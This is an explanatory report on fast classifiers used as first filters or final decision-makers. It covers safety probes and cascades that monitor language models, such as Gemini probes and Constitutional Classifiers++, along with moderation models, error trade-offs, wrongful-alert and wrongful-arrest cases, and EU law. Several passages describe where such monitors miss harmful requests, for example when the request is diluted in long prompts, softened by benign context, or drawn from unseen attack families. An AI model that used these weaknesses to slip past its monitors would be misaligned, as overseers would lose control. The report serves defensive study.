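# Small, fast classifiers as first filters and as final decision-makers

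## Fast classifiers and the two errors they make

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a chest X-ray as suspicious or clear. A fast classifier is a small model that does this in one quick step, returning a label or score without writing out any reasoning. Social platforms use fast classifiers on posts, hospitals use them on scans, and employers use them on job applications. AI companies run them on the requests people type into chatbots and on the actions of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools.

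The slower alternative is a person, or a large language model that reasons in writing before it answers. ROOST, an organisation that publishes open tools for online safety, notes that a reasoning model can emit hundreds of intermediate tokens (words or pieces of words) for each decision. This gets expensive on a busy platform. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) observe in *CoPE* that automated moderation has to run on every item, so it must either answer very quickly and lose some accuracy, or run after the post is public, when some of the harm may already have happened.

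The examples below come from text moderation and the monitoring of AI systems, but the terms for the two errors apply equally to classifying scans and job applications.

### From a few thousand parameters to a few billion

The smallest fast classifiers are probes. When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers, the activations, carry information about what the text is about, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as its only input. In the simplest version, the linear probe, training finds one weight for each number in the list. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and averages over the text. With $x_j$ for the activations at token $j$, $w$ for the weights and $n$ for the number of tokens, the output is

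$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

The large model already computes its activations to answer the user, so the probe adds only this bit of arithmetic. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts sent to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They report that the probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model would need for the same job, and their findings informed probes that Google now runs in Gemini. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the fraction at roughly a millionth. Both figures apply only when someone is already running the large model on the text and has access to its internals. A platform that wants to classify posts but runs no such model has no activations to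 reuse, so it doesn't get this saving.

Encoders are the next size up, typically with around a hundred million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). An encoder doesn't generate text. It processes a whole text in one pass and turns it into a list of numbers, from which a final layer computes the label. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) timed the 150-million-parameter encoder Ettin-150 against LlamaGuard 4, a 12-billion-parameter safety model from Meta that generates its verdict token by token. On the same machine, the encoder had a median response time of 3.6 milliseconds and processed 245 conversations a second, while LlamaGuard 4 had a median of 718 milliseconds and processed 1.3. Part of that gap may come from the machine, whose chips date from 2017. The encoder would still be about fifty times faster than a model of LlamaGuard 4's approximate size on a newer chip, which needs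 200 milliseconds.

Small models seem to lose less accuracy than one might expect, at least on public tests. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a lightweight encoder matched a far larger model that reasons before each verdict. The paper suggests that either this kind of moderation never required reasoning or current benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help. If the benchmarks are too easy, we can infer very little from the tie about hard cases.

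Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) built *LionGuard 2* for the Singapore government. A general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI turns the text into 3,072 numbers, and a small classifier, the head, turns those into an overall "unsafe" score and scores for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. Only the head needs training. It has 0.85 million parameters, takes up 3.2 megabytes, and retrains in under two minutes. The whole system handles about 300 tokens a second on a single ordinary processor, and the embedding step causes most of the delay. GovTech, the government's technology agency, owns only the head, so the system depends on a much larger encoder that OpenAI could change at any time. A lighter variant, whose code is on GovTech Singapore's *LionGuard* page, avoids this dependence by using EmbeddingGemma-300M, an encoder of about 300 million parameters that anyone can download.

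LionGuard 2 also shows what a small specialised model can do that a large general one may not. Singaporeans mix English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil within a sentence, and the model's 26,207 training texts are mostly comments from local forums. On Singlish, Chinese and Malay benchmarks, it scored higher than the commercial moderation services that Tan and colleagues tried. It performs less well on Tamil, and they recommend human oversight where the stakes are high.

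The largest fast classifiers are language models of a few billion parameters whose answer is limited to one token. CoPE, from the company Zentropi and researchers at Stanford, has 9 billion. Its input is a written content policy together with a piece of text, and its output is a single 1 or 0: the text meets the policy's criteria or it does not. Chakrabarti and colleagues report an answer in under 200 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre chip, and say the model also runs on a single cheaper card. (They also write that filtering before publication needs an answer within 100 milliseconds, a bar that their own published figure does not clearly meet.)

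The extra size makes CoPE more flexible. Training usually fixes the categories that a probe or an encoder detects, whereas a platform can change what CoPE looks for by editing a document. The developers trained the model on identical posts with opposite labels under permissive and strict policies, so it had to use the wording of the policy to predict the label rather than a general sense of what looks offensive. Zentropi's successor model, *CoPE-B-A4B*, released in May 2026, has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them on any one pass, and still answers with one token.

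### The score and the threshold

Behind the yes or no there is a number. A probe's output goes through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. For CoPE, the natural score is the probability that the model assigns to the token "1". The label appears only once somebody picks a threshold, the score above which a case counts as flagged. Everything below it is cleared. (Whether a score of 0.8 also means an 80% chance of being right is a separate matter, called calibration.)

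The people who deploy a classifier choose its threshold, and with it which errors they will tolerate. Tan and colleagues report their results at 0.5, the conventional default. Kramár and colleagues searched for the threshold with the lowest weighted error on a set of trial data. They gave a weight of 50 to the error rate on ordinary harmless traffic, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the rate of false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. Flagging an extra one per cent of ordinary requests therefore counted as ten times worse than missing an extra one per cent of attacks. Someone guarding against a rarer and more harmful kind of misuse might well reverse those weights, which would make the same probe behave quite differently.

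A threshold also has to be set separately for each model. Zentropi warns customers moving from the old CoPE to the new one that the new model concentrates more probability on its answer, so their old thresholds no longer fit and need to be reset using a labelled sample of their own traffic.

### Four outcomes

Each case either is what the classifier is looking for or is not, and the classifier either flags it or clears it. That makes four possible outcomes. Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, and a classifier produces these results:

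| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful items | 950 caught | 50 missed |
| 1,000 harmless items | 10 false alarms | 990 rightly cleared |

A miss (or "false negative") is a harmful item that the classifier clears, and a false alarm (or "false positive") is a harmless item that it flags. Four measures follow from the table.

- The catch rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags: 950 of 1,000, or 95%. Papers also call it recall or sensitivity.
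- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 10 of 1,000, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. The classifier flagged 960 items and 950 of them were harmful, so precision is 99%.
- The base rate is how common harmful items are among everything screened. Here it is 50%, because whoever built the test made it so.

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from one row of the table. Precision combines both rows, so it also depends on the base rate and falls steeply when harmful items are rare.

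Classifier mistakes often have simple causes. McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect high-stakes conversations, then wrote difficult examples by hand. In one, a user admitted leaving through the emergency exit to collect a food delivery. The probe flagged this message, but stopped flagging it when the word "emergency" was removed. A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day Barcelona itinerary, and lower scores like this can cause the probe to miss high-stakes conversations.

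Lowering the threshold makes the classifier flag more items of both kinds, so misses fall and false alarms rise. Raising it does the reverse. A classifier that flags every item misses nothing, so the share it catches is only informative alongside its false-alarm rate. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model in their comparison caught 55%. At false-alarm rates of 20% to 40%, the probes caught far more. Reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier, because moving the threshold only trades one for the other.

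### Why a single figure hides the error

The most familiar summary is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. In the table above it is 1,940 of 2,000, or 97%. A second classifier that catches 990 of the harmful items and raises 50 false alarms is also 97% accurate, but it misses 10 harmful items where the first missed 50, and it raises five times as many false alarms. If the items are instructions for building weapons, most people would want the second classifier. If a flag means that somebody loses an account, the choice is much less obvious, and accuracy doesn't help with it because it is the same for both classifiers.

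Researchers often prefer the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and catch rate $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$ and is high only when both are. It has the same defect. On Zentropi's own test of hate speech detection, three models tie at 0.87. The last two columns work out what that tie means for every 1,000 hateful posts in the test:

| Model | Precision | Catch rate | F1 | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
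| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 20 | about 280 |
| CoPE-B-A4B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 120 | about 140 |
| CoPE-B-A4B-MM (also handles images) | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 180 | about 60 |

One of these models misses nine times as much hate speech as another, and the headline number is identical.

High precision alone can also make a classifier look better than it is. When Chakrabarti and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on harassment, everything it flagged was harassment, a precision of 100%, but it caught only 17% of the cases. Some benchmarks can't reveal false alarms because they contain only unsafe prompts. LionGuard 2 has a perfect score on one of these, SimpleSafetyTests, but a program that flagged every text would score the same.

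An average over different kinds of input can also hide a failure on one kind. The plain linear probe in the Gemini work had a weighted error of about 6%, but it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts, probably because averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens dilutes the signal from one harmful request. A variant that used the highest running average missed under 2% of those attacks, but it flagged 14% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

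Even a full set of error rates describes a classifier's performance on only one test. Chakrabarti and colleagues reported that the original CoPE had a precision of 89% and a catch rate of 93% on hate speech. On the relabelled test that Zentropi published with the successor, the same model has a precision of 71% and a catch rate of 94%. Both tests are the developer's own, so an outsider has little basis for preferring one set of results to the other, and a platform with different posts and rules should expect different results again.

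Acceptable error rates depend on what happens after a classifier flags a case. A first filter is a classifier that sends the cases it flags to a stronger reviewer, either a person or a larger model, before anyone acts on them. A final decision-maker is the last person or system to judge a case before the outcome takes effect, and a fast classifier fills that role whenever nobody checks its answer. McKenzie and colleagues judged their probes, and most of the language models they compared them with, too weak to work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but thought the probes could be useful where a false alarm only triggers a closer look.

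## When a classifier's answer is the final decision

A classifier's answer is the final decision in a case unless a person or a stronger model reviews the case before the answer takes effect. The reviewer must have the authority to change the outcome and must actually judge the case. For example, when a platform uses a classifier to take down posts, the classifier makes the final decision on any post that disappears without such a review. The same test applies when a bank uses a classifier to refuse a loan or police use one to arrest a suspect.

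A classifier's decision is final even if it can be appealed, because the appeal comes after the decision takes effect. An appeal may restore a deleted account after three weeks, but the owner will have gone without it for that time based only on the classifier's output.

A classifier's answer can become the final decision in three ways. The deployer may never have given anyone the job of checking it. A person may be assigned to check but routinely sign off without examining the case. Or a reviewer may examine the case properly, but only after the outcome has taken effect, as when a platform hides a post at once and a moderator looks at it the next day.

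A deployer who has no reviewer can appoint one, and a deployer whose reviewer is too slow can delay the outcome until the review is done. A reviewer's habit of approving the classifier's answers without looking is harder to fix, because adding a second reviewer doesn't help if that person doesn't look either. The habit is also harder to detect, since a careful reviewer who agrees with the classifier every time leaves much the same record as one who never opens the file, except perhaps in the time spent on each case.

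### The answer that nobody reviews

If a reviewer sees only the cases that a first filter flags, the filter makes the final decision on every case it clears.

In the earlier example of 2,000 test items, a reviewer would see the 960 that the classifier flagged. Nobody would look at the other 1,040, which include 50 harmful ones. The share of items that nobody reviews is larger when harm is rare. If 1% of 100,000 items are harmful and the error rates stay the same, the classifier flags 1,940 items, and its answer is final for the remaining 98%. The reviewer can correct the false alarms but can't catch the harmful items that the classifier missed.

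Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use a system called Omnilert, which searches images from thousands of security cameras for firearms and sends an alert when it finds something that looks like one. Staff judge each alert, but when the system finds nothing, its answer is final because staff have no alert to judge. According to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the same product failed to detect a hidden gun before a deadly shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025. Better-trained reviewers would not have helped, because they would not have received an alert.

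The arrangement can also run the other way. A health insurer might pay claims automatically and send only the proposed refusals to a doctor, in which case the approvals are final by design. It is therefore too vague to ask whether a classifier is a final decision-maker. We have to ask separately about the cases it flags and the cases it clears. (Checking a sample of cleared cases can measure how many the filter gets wrong, but it leaves the filter's answer in place for every case outside the sample.)

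### Spam folders and ranked applicants

A spam filter reverses the usual pattern for a first filter, because the user reviews the messages it clears and may never open the folder that holds the messages it flags. The user can move a flagged message back to the inbox, so the filter's decision is not final by design, but it is final in practice if the user never opens the folder. A user who checks the folder every evening makes the final decision on most of their mail, but may still miss a job offer that expires at noon, before they look.

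A ranking can also be the final decision, though this is less obvious because the software rejects nobody. If 400 people apply for a job and a recruiter reads only the 30 applications that a program ranks highest, the recruiter decides on those 30. The ranking is final for the other 370, even though the recruiter could have kept reading. No one chose the cutoff, which fell wherever the recruiter stopped, so an applicant with the same score might have had a proper reading in a quieter month. A person has judged fewer than one in ten of the applicants, although the employer can truthfully say that a person makes every hiring decision.

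### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn detained four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after Omnilert mistook a bag of crisps for a gun. Several people reviewed the alert, and those responsible for deciding got it right, so this was not a case of a machine acting without human review.

The four students have since filed a lawsuit. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, they allege that the alert had a confidence rating of 90% and that Omnilert's monitoring team approved an image before forwarding it. Omnilert told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun.

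Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes what happened next. The alert went out for review at 7:04 p.m. The school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a police officer who works with the schools reviewed it and cancelled it by 7:06. Under the school system's rules, staff call the police only if the reviewers validate an alert, so the matter should have ended there. But at 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, the resource officer called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

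The school system's timeline puts the cancellation 17 minutes before the police arrived, and the lawsuit also puts it first. Some later coverage makes this order unclear. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* mentions the cancellation after describing the police search, as though the search had prompted it.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal reported an alert that her colleagues had already cancelled, and The Banner covered the findings. The alert went to fifteen people, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The cancellation also came by text, and the investigators thought someone zooming in on a phone screen could overlook it. The principal told them she noticed it only after speaking to police, who had by then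 cleared the school grounds.

In the investigators' account, the principal did not knowingly overrule anyone, but the students' lawyer describes the same events as an override. He told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that the principal had photos and video and still sent police, and he questioned whether she had the authority to send them. The lawsuit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. No court has ruled on these claims.

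On either account, the principal made the final decision on whether to call for a police response, not the classifier or the three people who reviewed its alert. The reviewers had the authority to cancel the alert, but she could still bring in the police by passing on the original image. If the officers had the picture, they had one more chance to change the outcome before they pointed their guns.

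Under the written procedure, as the superintendent had described it, a person must verify a threat flagged by Omnilert before police respond. That evening, people checked the image and found no threat, but police came anyway. A review has to determine what happens next as well as reach the right answer. Here, that would have required a cancellation to block any further action on the original alert. Omnilert now says that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The inspector general recommended that the schools reconsider how many people receive alerts. The school system has told administrators to take any concerns to its executive director of school safety or its executive director of schools.

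The inspector general also reported that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* calls the rest false positives, though a camera could detect a real weapon that needs no police response, such as a police officer's. The school system can only use Omnilert as a first filter, because if every alert went straight to the police, more than 99% of their responses would be unnecessary.

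### The arrest of Angela Lipps

In Baltimore County, the reviewers rejected the classifier's answer but could not control what happened next. In Fargo, North Dakota, the police accepted a face-recognition match they had misunderstood, and nobody who could have stopped the arrest found the mistake in time.

In April and May 2025, someone used stolen identities to withdraw money from banks in and around Fargo. Police in West Fargo, a neighbouring city, ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, a service that compares a face with billions of photos from the internet. It returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible match. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* reports that West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo police, and that a North Dakota judge signed a warrant on 1 July. Officers arrested Lipps on 14 July. Her lawyer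 in Fargo produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the crimes. The detective, the prosecutor and the judge then agreed to drop the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve, after more than five months in custody.

The match was only part of the reason she was detained for so long. Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million* reports that part of her time in the Tennessee jail also involved earlier, unrelated probation violations. Fargo police have said they couldn't determine whether those violations or a fight over extradition explained the delay.

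The match itself may not have been wrong. Clearview found someone who resembled the photograph on a fake ID, but the person using a fake ID isn't necessarily the person pictured on it. Fargo's detectives treated the match as an identification of the thief. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), they wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the banks' surveillance photos, which showed the woman who took the money.

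Formally, people made the final decision, since a detective had to seek the charges and a judge had to sign the warrant. Whether this amounted to independent review is in dispute. Fargo's then police chief, Dave Zibolski, said that investigators had taken additional steps "independent of AI", but Sottile found it unclear what other evidence tied Lipps to the crimes. Her lawyers say they have seen no sign that officers checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. In September 2026 she sued the city and the detective, as Ratanpal (2026) reported in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*. Her complaint says that the detective sought the warrant without corroborating the match, that she doesn't look like the woman in the surveillance footage, and that no bank witness identified her. If that is right, the match was in practice the final decision, even though a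 judge still had to sign the warrant. The court has yet to rule.

West Fargo had the same lead. Its police department told MPR News that it did not have enough evidence to charge anyone over the fraud in its own city, and it sent prosecutors no charges against Lipps. FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months* reports that, according to the lawsuit, a West Fargo investigator considered her as a suspect and declined to seek a warrant. Both cities had the same search result, so the software cannot explain why it led to an arrest warrant in Fargo but remained a lead in West Fargo.

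Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports the complaint's claim that West Fargo and the state of North Dakota both already had written rules against officers relying on face-recognition results alone. Fargo has since stopped using matches from other police departments, and its interim chief told A&E Crime + Investigation that the city has adopted a formal policy on the technology. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States that followed police reliance on face recognition.

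### How the law decides who decided

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human step in.

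The article applies only to decisions that are "solely" automated, so organizations could easily have avoided it if an employee clicking "confirm" counted as human involvement. The EU's data protection authorities partly closed this loophole in 2018 guidelines, which require oversight to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

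The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked the agency how it had calculated her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information to its clients, who made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

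The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The agency knows, but would owe her no explanation under Article 22. The judgment covers much of what this report calls finality by habit, because the test is how far the lender follows the score, not who signs the letter. The Court didn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score before the score becomes the decision. If a bank refuses 95% of applicants with poor scores, the score probably counts as the decision, but it may well not if the bank refuses 60% after reading their files.

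In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, so a lender could automate refusals that its loan officers could have handled. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026, and the current wording of Article 22 stands unless EU legislators adopt the change.

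The EU's Digital Services Act lets online platforms remove a post automatically, but they must give users at least six months to complain. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide those complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". A classifier's decision can therefore take effect without human review, as long as a person is involved if somebody objects. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. But if a classifier clears a harmful post and nobody reports it, the staff have no complaint to consider.

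Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many tools for recruitment and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output, and the article specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on it. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police from this requirement where they consider it disproportionate.

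These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amended Act postpones the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

A two-person check probably would not have protected Lipps. Two officers comparing her photograph with the one on the fake ID might both have agreed that the faces were alike. The police were wrong about what the match proved, and they would have needed the surveillance photos or her bank records to discover their mistake.

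Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, is narrower and stricter. Before a health insurer denies a claim or a request for prior authorisation on grounds that involve medical judgment, its medical director must review that denial individually. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Software therefore can't put such a denial into effect before the director reviews it, and the requirement for independent judgment is aimed at directors who sign denials without examining them. The law applies only to denials, so an insurer can still let a classifier approve claims by itself.

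## How a cheap first stage and a costlier second stage work together

Arizona asks a medical director to review every medical denial individually. Nobody can give that kind of attention to every post on a social platform or every command an AI agent runs. The usual compromise is triage, in which a fast classifier screens everything and a person or a larger model reviews only what the classifier passes on. When both stages are programs, engineers call the arrangement a cascade.

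The design goes back to a face detector that Paul Viola and Michael Jones published in 2001. Very few of the small windows in a photograph contain a face, so their program used a few quick tests to discard most windows and ran slower tests only on the rest.

### Four claims behind triage

The argument for triage depends on four claims:

1. Most of the traffic is harmless.
2. The cheap stage flags nearly everything sought while handing on only a small share of the traffic.
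3. The second stage is more accurate than the cheap one on the cases it receives.
4. The two stages make their mistakes on different cases.

If all four claims are true, an operator gets most of the second stage's accuracy at a fraction of its cost. They can check the claim about harmless traffic by labelling a random sample. Whether the other three hold depends on the pair of classifiers and the kind of traffic, so good results from one system are weak evidence that another will work as well.

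### What a cascade costs

Let $c_1$ be the cost of running the cheap stage on one case, $c_2$ the cost of running the second stage on one case, and $e$ the share of cases that the cheap stage hands on. Every case incurs the first cost and a share $e$ also incurs the second, so the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Running the second stage on every case would cost $c_2$ per case, so the cascade saves money only if $e$, the fraction of cases the first stage passes on, is below $1 - c_1/c_2$. If the first stage costs a hundredth as much as the second, the cascade saves money as long as less than 99% of cases are passed on. If the first stage costs a third as much, that limit falls to two thirds, and even if no cases were passed on, the cascade would still cost a third as much as running the second stage on everything.

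The share handed on depends on the base rate $b$, the cheap stage's catch rate $r_1$ and its false-alarm rate $f_1$:

$$e = b\,r_1 + (1-b)\,f_1$$

The classifier in the earlier example, with a catch rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, passes 1.94% of the traffic to the second stage when 1% of the traffic is harmful. If half the traffic were harmful, it would pass on 48%. Even if the first stage used no compute, the reduction in total compute would shrink from about fiftyfold to about twofold, which is why triage needs mostly harmless traffic.

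The average cost also does not show the added delay for some users. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026), which describes a cascade of language models that answer users' questions, notes that when the system escalates a query, the user waits for both passes. Those users would have had their answer sooner without the first stage.

### What a cascade catches

In the plainest cascade, the system flags a case only if both stages flag it. The overall catch rate $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$ are then products:

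$$R = r_1 \times r_2 \qquad F = f_1 \times f_2$$

Here $r_2$ and $f_2$ are the second stage's rates on the cases it receives, which may differ from its rates on all traffic. Suppose the first stage catches 95% of harmful cases and flags 10% of harmless ones, and the second stage catches 95% of the harmful cases that reach it and flags 5% of the harmless ones. Together they catch about 90% of all harmful cases and flag 0.5% of all harmless ones.

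Multiplying lowers both rates, but the operator wants only the false-alarm rate to fall. The second stage can remove false alarms, but it never receives the harmful cases that the first stage cleared, so $R$ can't exceed $r_1$ however accurate the second stage is. It therefore makes sense to set the first stage's threshold low and leave the extra false alarms to the second stage. One reason Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives for using a cascade is that its first stage can tolerate more false alarms, because a flag leads to a closer look instead of a refusal.

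Other cascades use two thresholds. The fast classifier clears cases below the lower one, flags cases above the upper one, and hands on the uncertain cases in between. If it flags a share $a$ of the harmful cases outright and hands on a share $h$, the catch rate is

$$R = a + h\,r_2$$

The second stage can now catch a harmful case that the fast classifier scored as probably harmless, unless the score was low enough to clear it outright. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way. One version of the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. They also report that sending 8% of prompts on to Flash gave better results than either the probe or Flash alone. (By the cost formula, sending on 8% of average-length prompts would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash alone, so the two figures probably describe different settings.)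 The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

*HydroJEV* (2026), which screens data from water networks for cyberattacks and faults, is more cautious about misses. Its design treats dismissing a real attack or fault as the most serious mistake. In one version, a case is dismissed only if a fast model and a separate classifier both label it harmless, and every other case goes to a language model. If each classifier misses 5% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss the same attack 0.25% of the time. The language model has more cases to review than it would with a single classifier, because either classifier can send it a case.

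### When the cheap stage is too weak

A cheap first stage can fail by passing too many cases to the second stage or by clearing cases it should have passed on. An operator will notice the first failure because it raises the bill. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision models, warns that a first stage with accuracy close to chance passes on 90% to 100% of cases, which eliminates the savings even if its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated.

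The other failure is not visible in the running costs. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, measured it on web requests by training detectors on some families of attack and testing them on an unseen family. The stronger stage of their cascade was Jev, a fast model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text. When allowed to pass on 5% of harmless requests, Jev alone passed on 99% of one unseen family. The researchers then put a cheaper model in front, so that Jev received only the fifth of the traffic that this model ranked as most suspicious.

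The cascade passed on only 19% of the same attacks when its first stage was a simple model based on short runs of characters, and 79% when it was ModernBERT, an encoder with 149 million parameters. With hand-written rules as the first stage, it passed on 97%, perhaps because nobody had fitted the rules to the known attack families. But on exploits for recently discovered vulnerabilities, the cascade with the rules passed on 73%, against 98% for Jev alone. Jev's own results may be inflated, since the attack families are public and TypeSafe doesn't disclose Jev's training data.

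Kisielewicz and colleagues estimate that screening ten million requests a day would cost about $93,000 a year at Jev's published price. Calling Jev on only a fifth of them would save roughly $74,000 of that, but would miss about a quarter of the recent exploits that Jev would otherwise have passed on. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the damage a successful exploit could do, but many businesses would pay the extra $74,000 to screen every request with Jev.

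A poor filter can also send more requests to the slow stage than a good one. Kisielewicz and colleagues projected a day with ten million requests, of which one in a thousand was an attack from the unseen family. With ModernBERT as the only fast stage, the slow stage would receive 99,261 requests, and ModernBERT would clear 6,509 of the 10,000 attacks. With Jev, the slow stage would receive 60,507 requests, and Jev would clear 248 attacks. However, Jev would raise more false alarms on the cases it decided by itself, with 30,969 a day against 2,664 for ModernBERT.

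### When the second stage adds little

A second stage that uses more computation can miss more unsafe texts than a simpler one when few false alarms are allowed. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning generally improved overall accuracy. But at a threshold that allowed false alarms on only 1% of safe texts, a fine-tuned safety classifier caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1 even when the answer was wrong, so no threshold could separate the confident mistakes from the correct answers.

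This counts against a reasoning second stage less than it might seem. If the first stage clears 90% of harmless cases, the second can wrongly flag 10% of the rest and the overall false-alarm rate will still be 1%. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning did better once they allowed more false alarms. But the harmless cases that reach the second stage are the ones the first wrongly flagged, so a 10% rate may be harder to achieve there than on ordinary traffic.

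The second stage may also be more accurate than the first on some cases and less accurate on others. Kramár and colleagues found that passing more prompts to the language model reduced the error only up to a point. Beyond that, the error rose because the language model's answers were replacing the probe's on prompts that the probe had been more likely to get right.

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) got a similar result on a different task, deciding which of two AI-written answers is better. They accepted Jev's confident verdicts and sent the other pairs to a reasoning judge. On 1,610 pairs, this was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than using GPT-6 for everything, at 41% of the cost. Jev costs 0.36% as much as GPT-6, so the cost formula implies that about 40% of the pairs were sent on, assuming they cost about as much to judge as the others. The advantage over GPT-6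 is only 14 or 15 pairs, so I would not conclude that the cascade is more accurate, but it evidently lost little or no accuracy.

A second stage removes false alarms only if it errs on different cases from the first. Suppose each stage has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated, a plain cascade has a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, but if they flag the same harmless cases, the rate stays at 5%. Differing mistakes also make the cascade miss more harmful cases. If each stage misses 5% of them, the cascade misses nearly 10% when the mistakes are unrelated, but only 5% when they coincide. A plain cascade can't use the second stage's ability to spot what the first overlooked, because the second stage never sees the cases that the first clears. Combining the two scores, or passing on some doubtful cases that the first stage would have cleared, makes use of that ability. This helps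 only if the stages' strengths differ, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* cites a study in which language models repeated about 96% of Jev's most confident mistakes.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers++ to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The figures are its own. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that scores Claude's activations while Claude writes its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores:

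$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe thus selects which exchanges the larger classifier examines and also supplies slightly more than half of the final score.

Anthropic tested the system on a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025, in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If every flag from the probe had led to a refusal, Claude would have refused about one exchange in 18, compared with one in 2,000 with the second stage.

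Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all queries refused, though Anthropic's public summary describes it as refusals of harmless queries. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so the figure is an upper limit on false alarms as a share of all queries.

The paper compares four systems:

| System | Computing cost, previous generation = 100 | Refusals on production traffic |
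|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that examines every exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% |
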